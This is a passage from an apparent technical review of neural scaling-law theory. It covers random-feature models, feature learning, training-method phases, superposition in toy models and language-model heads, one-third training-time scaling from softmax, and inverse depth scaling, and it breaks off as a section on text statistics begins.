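In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) used the theory to diagnose their own models. These models, called MIST, are a family of transformers that learn to fill in hidden parts of molecules written as text. The team trained 138 models with 393,000 to 603 million parameters and fitted the Chinchilla formula, with extra terms for badly chosen training settings. The fit was fairly loose, with an average error of 29%, and gave exponents of about 1 for parameters and 0.54 for data.

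Wadell and colleagues interpret the exponent of 1 as variance-limited scaling in model size and the exponent of 0.54 as resolution-limited scaling in data, which would make data the bottleneck. They recommend increasing the dataset roughly as the 1.75th power of the model size, whereas language-model developers usually increase both at about the same rate. They infer from 4/0.54 that the molecules lie on a manifold of dimension 7.4 or more. They call this low and suggest that the dataset covers the manifold poorly.

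Neither inference is secure. For deep networks, the predicted exponent is 1 in width but about 1/2 in parameter count, which is what N measures in this fit. Resolution-limited scaling on a simple enough task could also produce an exponent of 1, so the exponent alone is not enough to identify the regime. The value 7.4 is only a lower limit on the dimension, so the exponent cannot show that the dimension is low.

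### Merging the classes

If the exponent depends on the manifold of inputs, changing the task but not the inputs should leave it unchanged. Bahri and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They merged classes by meaning into broader categories, creating several tasks that used the same photographs but different numbers of categories. For each task, they trained a Wide ResNet, a deep image classifier, on training sets of different sizes and compared how the loss fell as the training set grew.

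The number of categories changed the loss but had no visible effect on the data exponent. In a companion experiment, the researchers kept the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and added random noise to the pixels, and the exponent changed strongly with the amount of noise. They conclude that the network may mostly be learning the structure of the images, whatever the classification task.

In this test, the exponent depended on the inputs rather than the task. A network that can tell 100 kinds of object apart has abilities that a network trained on a few broad categories lacks, yet their loss curves had about the same slope and differed in height. It would therefore be impossible to tell from the slope alone which of the two tasks a network had learned.

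Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, derive the same division theoretically. For m classes, their upper limit on the error is proportional to m^(2/d) × D^(-1/d), so the number of classes changes the coefficient but not the data exponent. They also regrouped the classes of CIFAR-100 in different ways and trained a vision transformer on each version. When they grouped classes by meaning, the error was about 0.036 × m^0.31 + 0.02. When they grouped them at random, the error hardly depended on m. They attribute the difference to geometry, because their derivation assumes one connected region per class and a random group consists of scattered patches of the manifold. They did not vary the amount of data, so the experiment supports the formula's coefficient but does not test its data exponent.

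The class-merging result comes from one dataset and one type of image classifier. "No visible effect" does not rule out a small effect, and merging classes by meaning keeps similar pictures together, so it changes the task only mildly.

The noise result has more than one possible explanation. Independent noise in every pixel spreads the images in all directions, which raises their dimension. But it also destroys information, so even an ideal classifier makes more mistakes. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that reversible changes to the training data preserve a scaling law, while changes that lose information alter it, partly by raising the lowest achievable error. If the fit has no term for this minimum error, raising it makes the loss curve look flatter.

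Other results from Bahri and colleagues show that the task can affect the exponent. They fitted linear models to CIFAR-10 images, using fixed features from untrained and trained networks, and compared the real labels with artificial targets generated from the same features. As the amount of data grew, the loss fell faster for the artificial targets, although the images were identical. This agrees with the formulas of Atanasov and colleagues, in which the exponent depends on how the target is spread over the directions of the data. Merging classes by meaning may have left that spread mostly unchanged.

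## Exponents from a solvable random-feature model

Maloney, Roberts and Sully first derived the formula L ∝ N^-α / (1 - N/D) in 2022. In the toy derivation at the start, a model with N parameters captured the N largest directions of the data by assumption. Maloney and colleagues instead used random matrix theory, the mathematics of large tables of random numbers, to calculate what N random features capture.

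### The data, the teacher and the student

Their model has four parts:

1. Each data point is a list of M independent Gaussian numbers, called latent because the student never sees them directly. The i-th has variance 1/i^(1+α).
2. A linear teacher produces the correct answer by multiplying each latent number by a random weight and adding up the results.
3. The student receives N features, each a random mixture of all M latent numbers. The mixtures never change.
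4. The student learns one weight per feature by ridge regression: it minimizes the squared error on D examples plus a penalty on large weights. This problem has an exact solution, so training time plays no role.

The size of the latent space, M, has to be much larger than N and D. The large latent space imitates the effect of nonlinear features on real data while keeping the mathematics linear. A CIFAR-10 photograph has only 3,072 input values, and linear mixtures of them can't add new directions. But when Maloney and colleagues passed the photographs through random ReLU units, the power law in the covariance spectrum continued past the 3,072nd direction, up to the number of features or the number of photographs, whichever was smaller.

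### How the exponent comes out

Suppose that data are unlimited, and let Δ be the total variance that the features miss. On average over the random mixtures, N features capture a share

N λ_i / (N λ_i + Δ)

of direction i, where λ_i is its variance. These shares add up to N, which determines Δ. In other words, N features can capture N directions' worth of variation in total, and the directions with the most variance get nearly a full share each. For the power-law spectrum with a very large M, the solution is

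Δ = k × N^-α, where k = [(π/(1+α)) / sin(π/(1+α))]^(1+α).

Because the teacher's weights are random, the test loss is proportional to Δ, so the scaling exponent is α.

With α = 0.5, k is 3.76 and the shares are as follows:

| Direction | Variance | Captured by 1,000 features | Captured by 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 89% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.00003 | 21% | 89% |
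| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.8% | 21% |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 features reduces the missed variance from 4.6% to 1.4% of the total, so the loss falls by 68%. A model that captured exactly the top N directions would miss 2.4% at N = 1,000 and 0.8% at N = 10,000. Using random features therefore nearly doubles the coefficient but leaves the exponent unchanged.

The last column repeats the one before it, shifted down by one row. The larger model captures direction 1,000 exactly as well as the smaller one captures direction 100. This self-similarity, which depends on the spectrum, makes the loss a power law. If all M directions had the same variance, the same equation would give a missed share of 1 - N/M, which is linear in N.

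### The plateau and the breakdown

When data are also limited and the penalty on large weights is well chosen, simulations of the model closely follow

L = L_0 × (1/N + 1/D)^α.

With α = 0.5 and 10,000 examples, increasing the features from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the loss by 57%. The next tenfold increase cuts it by 26%, and all further increases together cut it by less than 5%, because the amount of data then limits the loss. Increasing both features and data tenfold always cuts the loss by 68%, so it is best to increase them in proportion. Hoffmann's team reached the same conclusion for language models, although Maloney and colleagues warn that their own argument may not apply to networks that learn features.

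The power law breaks down near the latent dimension M, where there are no more directions to learn. While N and D are both below M, subtracting M^-α from the bracketed term gives a better fit. If M is 100,000 and data are plentiful, the loss at 10,000 features is 32% below the pure power law. Once N and D both exceed M, the loss is zero if the training answers contain no noise. With noise, it falls as 1/D, which is faster than before if α is below 1. Maloney and colleagues suggest that such a change of slope in a real model could mean the model has reached the latent dimension of its data, but they saw no sign of this in the language models of 2022.

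### Whether scaling laws need feature learning

The student model reproduces the power law and the plateau with fixed features, so Maloney and colleagues infer that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws.

Maloney and colleagues' model proves that a power law is possible without feature learning, but the exponents of real networks may still depend on it. A network's initial features could give one power law and its trained features a steeper one, and both would be straight lines on a log-log plot. To tell whether feature learning changes the exponent, researchers have to compare a trained network's exponent with the one its initial features would give. Maloney's team leaves this question open. They sketch how to add a small amount of feature learning to their model, and note that it could raise or lower the loss depending on the data. In the solved model, the exponents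 for parameters and data are always equal, and they suggest that feature learning might explain why Kaplan's team measured different ones.

### Feature learning and training time

In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) made this comparison in a model that learns by gradient descent. Their theory uses the spectrum and a number β that describes the target. The variance of the target beyond the k-th direction falls as k^(-(1+α)β), so when β is large, most of the target depends on the leading directions. They call a target hard if β is below 1. The random teacher of Maloney and colleagues has β = α/(1+α), so it is always hard.

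With fixed features, the derivation takes two steps:

1. Gradient descent learns each direction at a speed proportional to its variance. After t steps, it has learned the directions with variance above about 1/t.
2. These are the first t^(1/(1+α)) directions, so the remaining loss falls as t^-β.

If the features can also change, a hard target strengthens them throughout training. Suppose the loss falls as t^-χ. Bordelon and colleagues show that the neural tangent kernel, which sets the speed of learning, then grows as t^(1-χ). After t steps, the network has learned the directions with variance above about t^-(2-χ), which leaves a loss of t^-β(2-χ). The two expressions for the loss have to agree, so

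χ = β(2 - χ), which gives χ = 2β/(1+β).

This exponent is larger than β for every hard target and nearly twice as large when β is small. For targets with β above 1, the kernel stops growing and the exponent stays at β, though feature learning can still reduce the coefficient.

In the example with α = 0.5, β is 1/3 and the exponents are:

| Resource | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
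| Model size | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Training time | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Compute, optimally divided | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A thousandfold increase in compute reduces the loss to 25% of its initial value with fixed features and to 18% with learned ones. The optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.4 with fixed features and 0.5 with learned ones.

The exponent for model size stays the same because the model is designed so that training can strengthen or weaken combinations of the N initial features but cannot create features outside their span. Without this restriction, even a model with one feature could fit the whole target. The result therefore doesn't show whether feature learning improves the model-size exponent of a real network.

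Bordelon and colleagues tested the training-time formula on ordinary nonlinear networks. For functions on a circle, where they could set β directly, the predicted exponents were accurate for both hard and easy targets. Their two image tasks, enlarged versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, were hard in this sense. The MNIST networks followed the exponent predicted by the feature-learning theory. The CIFAR-10 networks followed it at first but later improved even faster than the theory predicted, especially when feature learning was strong. The initial features alone do not determine the training-time exponent in these networks. The experiments used squared error and small image networks, so they don't show how large the effect is in language models.

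### The effect of the training method

Even with fixed features, the exponent depends on how the model trains. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a similar model trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small random batch of examples. The model sees each example only once. They asked which model size gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, and found four phases that differ in what holds back the loss:

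- In Phase I, which includes the hard targets, the limit is the number of features. It pays to train each model nearly to its final loss before moving to a larger one.
- In Phase II, the random mixing spreads a small part of the leading directions over many others, where the model learns it very slowly. It is better to stop early and use a larger model.
- In Phase III, which has the easiest targets, noise from the random batches also slows training.
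- Phase IV has noise and limited capacity together. It occurs only when the variances fall more slowly than 1/i.

For the random teacher with α = 0.5, their formula gives a compute exponent of 0.2, which agrees with the fixed-feature result above. In Phase III the exponent is 1 - 1/(2(1+α)), which does not depend on the target, so with α = 0.5 it is 0.67 for every target in that phase. Optimizer noise partly determines this exponent, so a different training method might change it even on identical data.

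Over a large part of the phase diagram, the best model size grows as the square root of compute, close to what Hoffmann's team measured. This agreement is weak evidence for the model, because very different spectra and targets give the same square root. Paquette and colleagues also warn that measured exponents were still drifting towards their theoretical values in models that took a day to train on one A100 graphics processor. Near the boundary between two phases, the drift can continue over a very wide range of sizes.

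### Power laws from the target alone

In Maloney and colleagues' model, the power law has to be in the data. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts it in the target instead. The inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and the strength of the target along its i-th direction falls as i^-γ.

The analysis covers two kinds of two-layer network that learn features. The simpler kind, a diagonal network, multiplies each input by two trainable weights, one after the other, and adds up the results. It can represent only linear functions, but it learns differently from a linear model. A penalty on the squares of both weights acts as a penalty on the absolute size of their product, which pushes weak connections to exactly zero and keeps strong ones. The second kind squares random-looking combinations of the inputs. Training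 adjusts these combinations, and the network selects directions in a similar way.

With noisy answers and the best penalty, the loss falls with exponent 1 - 1/(2γ) in the amount of data D, apart from logarithmic factors for the diagonal network. The derivation again counts directions. A direction can be recovered once its strength exceeds the noise in the estimate, which falls as 1/√D. The number of recovered directions therefore grows as D^(1/(2γ)), and the loss is the combined strength of the directions still below the noise. With γ = 1, a hundred times as much data recovers ten times as many directions and cuts the loss to a tenth. After the network has recovered every direction, the loss falls as 1/D.

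Ridge regression on the same inputs favours no direction, so by the equal-variance formula, with D in place of N, it captures only a share D/M of the target. Feature learning can thus produce a power law where fixed features give none, and the covariance spectrum of the inputs contains no information about the exponent. The class-merging experiment of Bahri and colleagues suggested instead that the exponent depends on the inputs and hardly on the task. Whether the inputs or the task matters more appears to depend on the network and the data.

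Defilippis and colleagues extend equations beyond the range in which mathematicians have proved them, although simulations agree closely. Their calculations describe the best solution training could find, but not how training reaches it. If the penalty is too weak, the loss can rise as data are added, because the network starts to fit the noise.

### The model applied to word frequencies

*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) applied the random-feature approach to text. A bigram model predicts the next word from the current word alone. Here, each of the d words in the vocabulary has a fixed embedding of N random numbers, and training adjusts only the weights that turn embeddings into predictions. Enoch and Dohmatob measure how much the model's squared error exceeds that of a bigram model with no limit on N.

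Under Zipf's law, the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to i^-a. Each word's frequency serves as a variance, and the missed variance follows the same equation as in the model of Maloney and colleagues. If a is above 1, the excess error falls as N^-(a-1).

However, a is below 1 in both text collections that Enoch and Dohmatob measured (0.935 for WikiText-2 and 0.944 for OpenWebText). The theory gives no power law in N when a is below 1. Instead, in the limit of a large vocabulary, widening the embeddings has almost no effect until N is a sizeable fraction of d.

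Real vocabularies are finite and both values of a are close to 1, so the borderline case a = 1 is a useful guide. In that case, with plentiful data, the excess error is proportional to log(d/N) as long as N is much smaller than d. For a vocabulary of d = 50,000 words, increasing N from 10 to 100 numbers per word cuts the error by 27%, and increasing it from 100 to 1,000 cuts it by 37%. Under a power law, the two percentages would be equal.

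The predicted curves closely matched experiments on both collections, so the theory is accurate for this model. But its power law applies to steeper word frequencies than those of the text it was tested on. Large language models follow a power law in model size, which must come from something the bigram model lacks, such as longer contexts, learned embeddings or the next-token loss. Enoch and Dohmatob leave the first two for future work.

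### Directions of variance and skills

Maloney and colleagues derive an exponent from a spectrum, and their formula fits simulations of their model very well. The model is an incomplete account of real networks because feature learning, the target and the training method can all change the exponent.

The model also predicts that directions with more variance are learned first, and the equation for the shares gives the number of features each one needs. Each direction is learned gradually. With α = 0.5, raising its captured share from 10% to 90% takes about 19 times as many features. But a direction is not the same as a skill, which may depend on thousands of directions, including some with very little variance. The model has no rule for assigning directions to tasks.

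The theory also cannot identify any skills, because its data contain none. The latent numbers are Gaussian noise, and the teacher is a random weighted sum. In this model, noise with the right spectrum scales as well as text would. Shuffling the variances among the latent numbers would change what the student learns first without changing the expected loss curve.

Maloney and colleagues found a limit to that equivalence when they used their Gaussian data as the input to a nonlinear network. They reduced each data point to 784 random mixtures of its latent numbers, to match the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and passed the result through 20,000 random ReLU units. The loss stopped improving at about 784 examples. When they used MNIST images of sevens and nines instead, the loss kept falling as they added thousands more examples.

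In separate tests, the ReLU units extended the power law in the spectrum for both kinds of data, so the spectrum alone does not explain the difference. Maloney and colleagues attribute it to information lost when the Gaussian data is reduced to 784 values. This discards latent numbers that the answer depends on, and no later processing can recover them. The pixels of a handwritten digit still contain nearly everything needed to tell a seven from a nine, so additional nonlinear features still help.

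## Exponents from superposition, softmax and depth

Apart from the variance-limited exponent of 1, every exponent discussed so far has depended on the data. Liu and Gore argue that in large language models, the network itself determines the exponents. In their account, the overlap of stored features sets the exponent for width, the softmax function sets the one for training time, and the similarity of the layers sets the one for depth.

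### Storing more features than dimensions

A language model of width m represents each token by m numbers, usually a few thousand at most. But its vocabulary may contain more than 50,000 tokens, and it also has to represent more abstract concepts. Only m directions can be perpendicular to one another, so the model has to either drop some of these features or store them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

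Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this choice in a toy model adapted from one by Anthropic:

1. Each data point is a list of n feature values. Feature i is active with probability p_i, and its strength when active is a random number between 0 and 2. On average, one feature is active at a time.
2. The model has a vector of m numbers for each feature, with m much smaller than n. It multiplies the vectors of the active features by their strengths and adds them up.
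3. To read out a feature, the model measures how far this sum extends along the feature's vector, adds a constant (the bias) and replaces negative results with zero.
4. Training adjusts the vectors and biases to minimize the squared error between the outputs and the original values.

The model has kept a feature if the feature's vector has a length close to 1, and dropped it if the length is close to 0. Liu and colleagues controlled how many features the model kept, without changing the data, by adjusting weight decay, which normally shrinks all weights at each training step. With positive weight decay, the model keeps roughly the m most frequent features (weak superposition). With negative weight decay, which pushes every vector towards length 1, it keeps nearly all n (strong superposition).

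### Weak superposition

Suppose the model reproduces the m most frequent features perfectly and outputs zero for the rest. All the error then comes from the dropped features. The average squared strength of an active feature is 4/3, so

L = 4/3 × (p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + ... + p_n).

The loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. A power law in the feature frequencies gives a power law in the loss, as a power law in the variances did in the toy derivation at the start. If p_i is proportional to i^-a, with a above 1 and n much larger than m, the loss exponent is a - 1. When Liu and colleagues made the frequencies fall exponentially or linearly with rank, the loss did not follow a power law.

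### Strong superposition

If the model keeps all the features, the error comes from overlaps between their vectors. The overlap of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. For example, if three such vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each pair has an overlap of -1/2 and a squared overlap of 1/4.

When many unit feature vectors share m dimensions, their squared overlaps average about 1/m. If one vector's direction is the first of m perpendicular axes, the squared components of any other vector along those axes add up to 1. When the vectors point evenly in all directions, the squared component along the first axis, which is the squared overlap, therefore averages 1/m. No arrangement of a very large number of vectors can make this average noticeably smaller. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√m, or 0.1 at a width of 100.

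These small overlaps could still ruin the output. With 10,000 features and a width of 100, one active feature leaks into 9,999 other outputs, and the squared leaks add up to about 100 times the squared signal. The bias and the cut-off at zero prevent this. Suppose that one feature is active at a time and that no overlap is larger than 1/√m. Since the strength is at most 2, no leak is larger than 2/√m, and a bias of -2/√m pushes all of them below zero, where the cut-off removes them. The bias also lowers the correct output by up to 2/√m, which leaves a squared error of at most

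L = (2/√m)^2 = 4/m.

The loss falls as 1/m, and the feature frequencies do not appear in the formula. The linear models of the previous section have no cut-off at zero, so they cannot remove interference this way.

However, at most about m^2/2 vectors can keep all their overlaps near 1/√m. If there are more features than this, the rarest ones have to share directions more closely. In the worst case, the model cannot reproduce them at all. They then contribute their total frequency beyond rank m^2/2, which falls as m^-2(a-1). In the experiments, the measured exponent was close to

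max(1, 2(a - 1)).

| Frequency exponent a | Weak: exponent | Weak: loss left at 10 times the width | Strong: exponent | Strong: loss left at 10 times the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 63% | 1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 32% | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 2 | 1% |

Liu and colleagues observed this rule but did not derive it. It is surprising that the rule takes the larger exponent, because the slower of two added power laws eventually dominates, which would give the smaller one. Liu and colleagues suggest that training optimizes which features are represented well so that the loss falls as fast as possible, but they cannot predict where the switch happens. Most of their tests used 1,000 features and widths of 10 to 100. At widths above about 45, all 1,000 features fit within the limit of m^2/2, so the rule could fail over a wider range.

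The exponent stayed close to 1 for very different frequency distributions. With 10,240 features and strong superposition, it was 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponentially falling frequencies, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law with a = 1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 for a linear decline. Increasing the average number of active features raised the loss roughly in proportion but left the exponent unchanged.

### The test on language models

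To apply the theory to real models, Liu and colleagues treated tokens as features. A language model's final layer (the language-model head) has one vector of m numbers per token, and it scores each token by comparing that vector with the model's internal state. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

The heads represented far more tokens than they had dimensions, and the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. Liu and colleagues measured the loss on four collections of text and fitted a power law in width, plus a constant for the loss unrelated to model size, which gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. They also inferred a width exponent for the Chinchilla models, whose parameter count grows as the width to the power 2.52. Multiplying 2.52 by the corrected parameter exponent of 0.35 gives 0.88 ± 0.06.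 Both values are near the predicted 1, though about two standard errors below it.

Token frequencies fell with an exponent close to 1, for which weak superposition predicts a width exponent close to 0. The measured width exponent of 0.91 is therefore evidence against weak superposition, if tokens are the right features. The overlaps are weaker evidence, because random vectors in m dimensions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m.

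The mapping from the toy model to language models leaves out a lot. Tokens are only the most visible things a language model represents, and nobody has a complete list of the others. The toy model reproduces its input, whereas a language model predicts the next token using transformer layers, which the toy model lacks. In the four families, wider models also tend to have more layers, so the fitted exponent mixes the effects of width and depth. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the measurements support one interpretation of the head but "do not identify the mechanism of loss scaling throughout the network."

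### Softmax and training time

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. A token gets nearly all the probability only if its logit is far above the others. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the slow growth of the logits can produce a power law in training time.

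Consider a choice between two tokens, and suppose that the model already ranks them correctly on every input. The logit of the correct token exceeds the other by β × g, where g is a fixed gap that differs between inputs and β is a common scale that grows during training. The loss on one input is ln(1 + e^(-βg)):

| Scale β | Loss for a clear case, g = 0.5 | Loss for a close call, g = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
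| 2 | 0.313 | 0.644 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.474 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.007 |

As β grows, only inputs with a gap below about 1/β still contribute much to the loss. If gaps near zero are about as common as slightly larger ones, the fraction of such inputs is proportional to 1/β. The exponent then follows in three steps:

1. The average loss is c/β for some constant c.
2. Training changes β in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is c/β^2. The larger β is, the more slowly it grows.
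3. A quantity that grows at a rate proportional to 1/β^2 increases as the cube root of time. Since β ∝ τ^(1/3), the loss falls as τ^(-1/3).

The variable τ is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. Halving the loss requires doubling β, which takes an eightfold increase in τ. How common close calls are affects the constant c but not the exponent. When a model sees each text once and the training settings are comparable, τ is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so the predicted data exponent is also 1/3.

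The law holds only when the target distribution is peaked and the model's predictions are already fairly sharp but still much less sharp than the target. In the toy experiments, flat targets gave a much faster, roughly exponential decline. But the exponent of 1/3 also appeared with power-law data, with extra layers and in a small network that classified handwritten digits.

For language models, Liu and colleagues estimated the sharpness of the target from the Chinchilla loss floor of 1.69 nats. If logits were independent Gaussians, matching this entropy would require a standard deviation of at least 6.87, which is above the value of about 4.55 where the peaked regime starts. This leaves little room for an intermediate stage, although many tokens are far more predictable than the average.

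They then measured the loss of the Pythia models at checkpoints saved during training. After they subtracted a fitted constant from each loss curve, the curves of different model sizes nearly coincided and had exponents close to 1/3. OLMo, another family of open models, behaved similarly. The spread of Pythia's output logits grew with an exponent near 1/3 at first, but then levelled off while the loss kept falling at the same rate, which did not match the derivation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the weights were still rotating towards better directions, a process their solvable theory does not cover.

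*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) offers a different explanation for the mismatch. A transformer also uses softmax inside its attention heads, which set how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. In new toy models, any softmax that had to learn a sharp distribution slowed training to the same 1/3 law, wherever it was in the network. The theory also no longer requires a particular loss function, because any smooth measure of the difference between two distributions gives a loss proportional to 1/β, as long as close calls exist.

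In Pythia and OLMo, the logits that kept growing late in training were in some attention heads. Liu and colleagues also trained a new copy of the 160-million-parameter Pythia to match the finished model's logits, using squared error and no output softmax. The output logits levelled off, but those of some attention heads kept growing with an exponent near 1/3, and the tail of the loss followed the same law. The output softmax therefore cannot be the only cause. The paper supports the earlier study's exponent but contradicts its explanation of which part of the network is responsible. It doesn't address scaling with model size.

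Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), a separate group in Leipzig, derived the same exponent more rigorously in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*. They solved a one-layer classifier trained on each example once, including the noise from small training batches. Its loss and error rate both fell with exponent 1/3, even though the inputs had no power-law spectrum. They describe the mechanism as complementary to explanations based on the data, because it governs only late training. Inputs with a structured spectrum changed the early part of the curve but not its final slope.

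### Depth and averaging

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the hidden state, the list of m numbers that represents a token on its way through the network. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compared three ways in which a model might use its layers:

- **Composition.** Each layer builds more abstract features from those of the layer before. The exponent would then depend on the structure of the data.
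- **Small steps along a smooth path.** With ℓ layers, each step misses the path by about 1/ℓ^2. If the misses are independent, they add up to about √ℓ × 1/ℓ^2, or ℓ^(-3/2). The loss is quadratic in small errors, so it falls as 1/ℓ^3.
- **Averaging.** Each layer makes its own noisy attempt at the same transformation and contributes a share of 1/ℓ. Independent errors partly cancel, so the loss falls as 1/ℓ, as in variance-limited scaling.

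Their measurements on language models favour averaging. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the first and last layers changed the hidden state a lot, while the middle layers rotated it by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper models, each rotation was smaller, roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ. Successive updates also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which would be unexpected if the layers followed a smooth path. When Liu and colleagues trained small networks to imitate teachers of known structure, the exponent was 3 for smooth teachers after full training and 1 for teachers with unrelated layers.

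Liu and colleagues also refitted about 200 of the Chinchilla runs with separate terms for width and depth. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The depth estimate is imprecise, but it is far from 3. They did not derive the formula itself, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms could give the same exponent.

Layers can do different jobs even if they also average out noise. When Liu and colleagues traced how a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", they found that an earlier group of layers recalled facts about the Space Needle and a later group picked out the city. Adding layers may enlarge each group and reduce its noise without adding a new kind of step.

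In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated why layers would behave alike. They gave small transformers a list of labelled examples and had them predict the label of a new input. With linear attention, which has no softmax, the model could not single out the relevant examples. On an easy task that only required copying the matching example's label, it learned strong directions of the data in the first few layers but needed many more layers to learn weak ones. The loss followed a power law in depth, with an exponent that depended on the spectrum.

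With softmax attention, one layer fully solved the easy task, so further layers added nothing. On a harder task, the model had to average the labels of the two most relevant examples, which is hard to do exactly with softmax attention. The loss then fell as 1/ℓ towards a floor for every spectrum tested, and strong and weak directions improved together. Peng and colleagues split the loss exactly into an error that all layers share, which sets the floor, and an error that differs between layers, which averages out. The experiments show that softmax can remove the influence of the spectrum, but the depth law depends on the task and disappears when one layer is enough.

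### The claim that exponents are fixed

Liu and Gore combine the three laws into one formula for language models:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L_0.

The data and the details of the architecture affect the four constants but not the exponents. The formula also implies an exponent for the number of parameters, N, where N is about 12 × m^2 × ℓ. The ratio of width to depth that gives the lowest loss is the same for every N. At that ratio, both grow as N^(1/3), so the part of the loss that depends on model size falls as N^(-1/3), close to the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34. If parameters and data also grow in the best proportion, the reducible loss falls as compute to the power -1/6, or by 32% for each tenfold increase in compute.

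Most of the published fits hold the exponents at their theoretical values and adjust only the constants. As a check, Liu and Gore also let the exponents vary. They used Pythia, the Chinchilla runs and Farseer, a third family of language models:

| Exponent | Theory | Pythia | Chinchilla | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time or data | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
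| Width | 1 | | 0.87 ± 0.06 | |
| Depth | 1 | | 0.97 ± 0.20 | |
| Parameters | 0.33 | | | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The agreement is good but not exact. The Chinchilla width exponent is about two standard errors below 1, and the Farseer parameter exponent is about three standard errors below 1/3. Liu and Gore excluded runs they considered insufficiently trained for the theory to apply, including 80 of the 404 Farseer runs.

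The Chinchilla runs are compatible with a data exponent of 1/3, but also with other values. The depth study found 0.30, Liu and Gore found 0.34, and the fits compared at the start range from 0.28 to 0.46.

All three families learned from broad mixtures of text, so their similar exponents do not show that a model trained on very different data would have the same ones. The main evidence that exponents do not depend on the data comes from the toy models, where the researchers varied the frequencies or the spectrum directly. Liu and Gore present this independence as a hypothesis that needs more testing. They suggest that exponents derived from the data, such as the 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues predict from text statistics, describe an earlier stage of training.

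If the claim is right, the constants are what developers can improve. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is (c_D/c_N)^3, where c_D and c_N are the coefficients for data and parameters, so a 10% increase in c_D raises the ratio by about a third. The fitted ratios are 21 for Farseer, 36 for Chinchilla and 60 ± 38 for Pythia. These model families differ in architecture and training settings as well as data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

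### What fixed exponents imply for skills

Under weak superposition, a measured exponent gives some information about what a model has learned. It shows how fast feature frequencies fall, and the model's width gives roughly how many features it keeps. With a list of features ranked by frequency, one could then identify which features those are. Under strong superposition, nearly every frequency distribution gives an exponent of 1. A model trained on recipes would have the same exponent as one trained on computer code, so one could not use the exponent to tell them apart or to identify what either can do.

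Superposition may also change the order in which a model learns features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained a toy model to reproduce 1,024 features of unequal frequency and importance. When each feature had its own dimension, the model learned them one after another, the most frequent first. The loss fell with an exponent that depended on the data and was only 0.09 for one set of slowly falling frequencies. When Chen and colleagues gave the model fewer dimensions than features, it learned all the features in parallel, and the exponent in the middle of training was about 1 for every distribution they tried.

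The paper does not derive this exponent, which differs from the 1/3 of language models, perhaps because the paper's model uses squared error and has no softmax. Both versions of the model produce power laws, although one learns features in sequence and the other learns them together. A power law in the loss is therefore not evidence that a model learns common skills before rare ones.

The loss can also fall without any change in a model's answers. In the derivation of the one-third law, the model ranks the tokens correctly from the start, and its loss falls as a power law only because it becomes more confident. In Kühn and colleagues' classifier, accuracy improves too, but not always at the same rate as the loss. If the learning rate falls as one over the square root of training time, the error rate falls with an exponent of 0.42 and the loss with an exponent of 0.17.

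In the superposition study, Liu and colleagues remark that models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition may differ in emergent abilities such as reasoning, or in how well they respond to reinforcement learning. They did not test this on language models, but their toy model shows how it could happen. A model with a loss of 0.04 could drop features that account for 3% of all occurrences and reproduce the others perfectly, or it could keep every feature, including the rarest, but get the strength of each wrong by 0.2.

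## Exponents from the statistics of text

Cagnetta and colleagues derive the data exponent from two statistics of the text, rather than from the network as Liu and Gore do. The first is how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and the second is how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer.

A model needs little text to learn that "of" often comes just before "the", because the pair is common. It needs far more to learn that a name in one sentence makes the same name more likely twenty tokens later, because that link is weaker and harder to distinguish from chance. A model's prediction horizon is the distance over which it can usefully take earlier tokens into account, given the amount of text it trained on. In this theory, more data lowers the loss mainly by extending the horizon.

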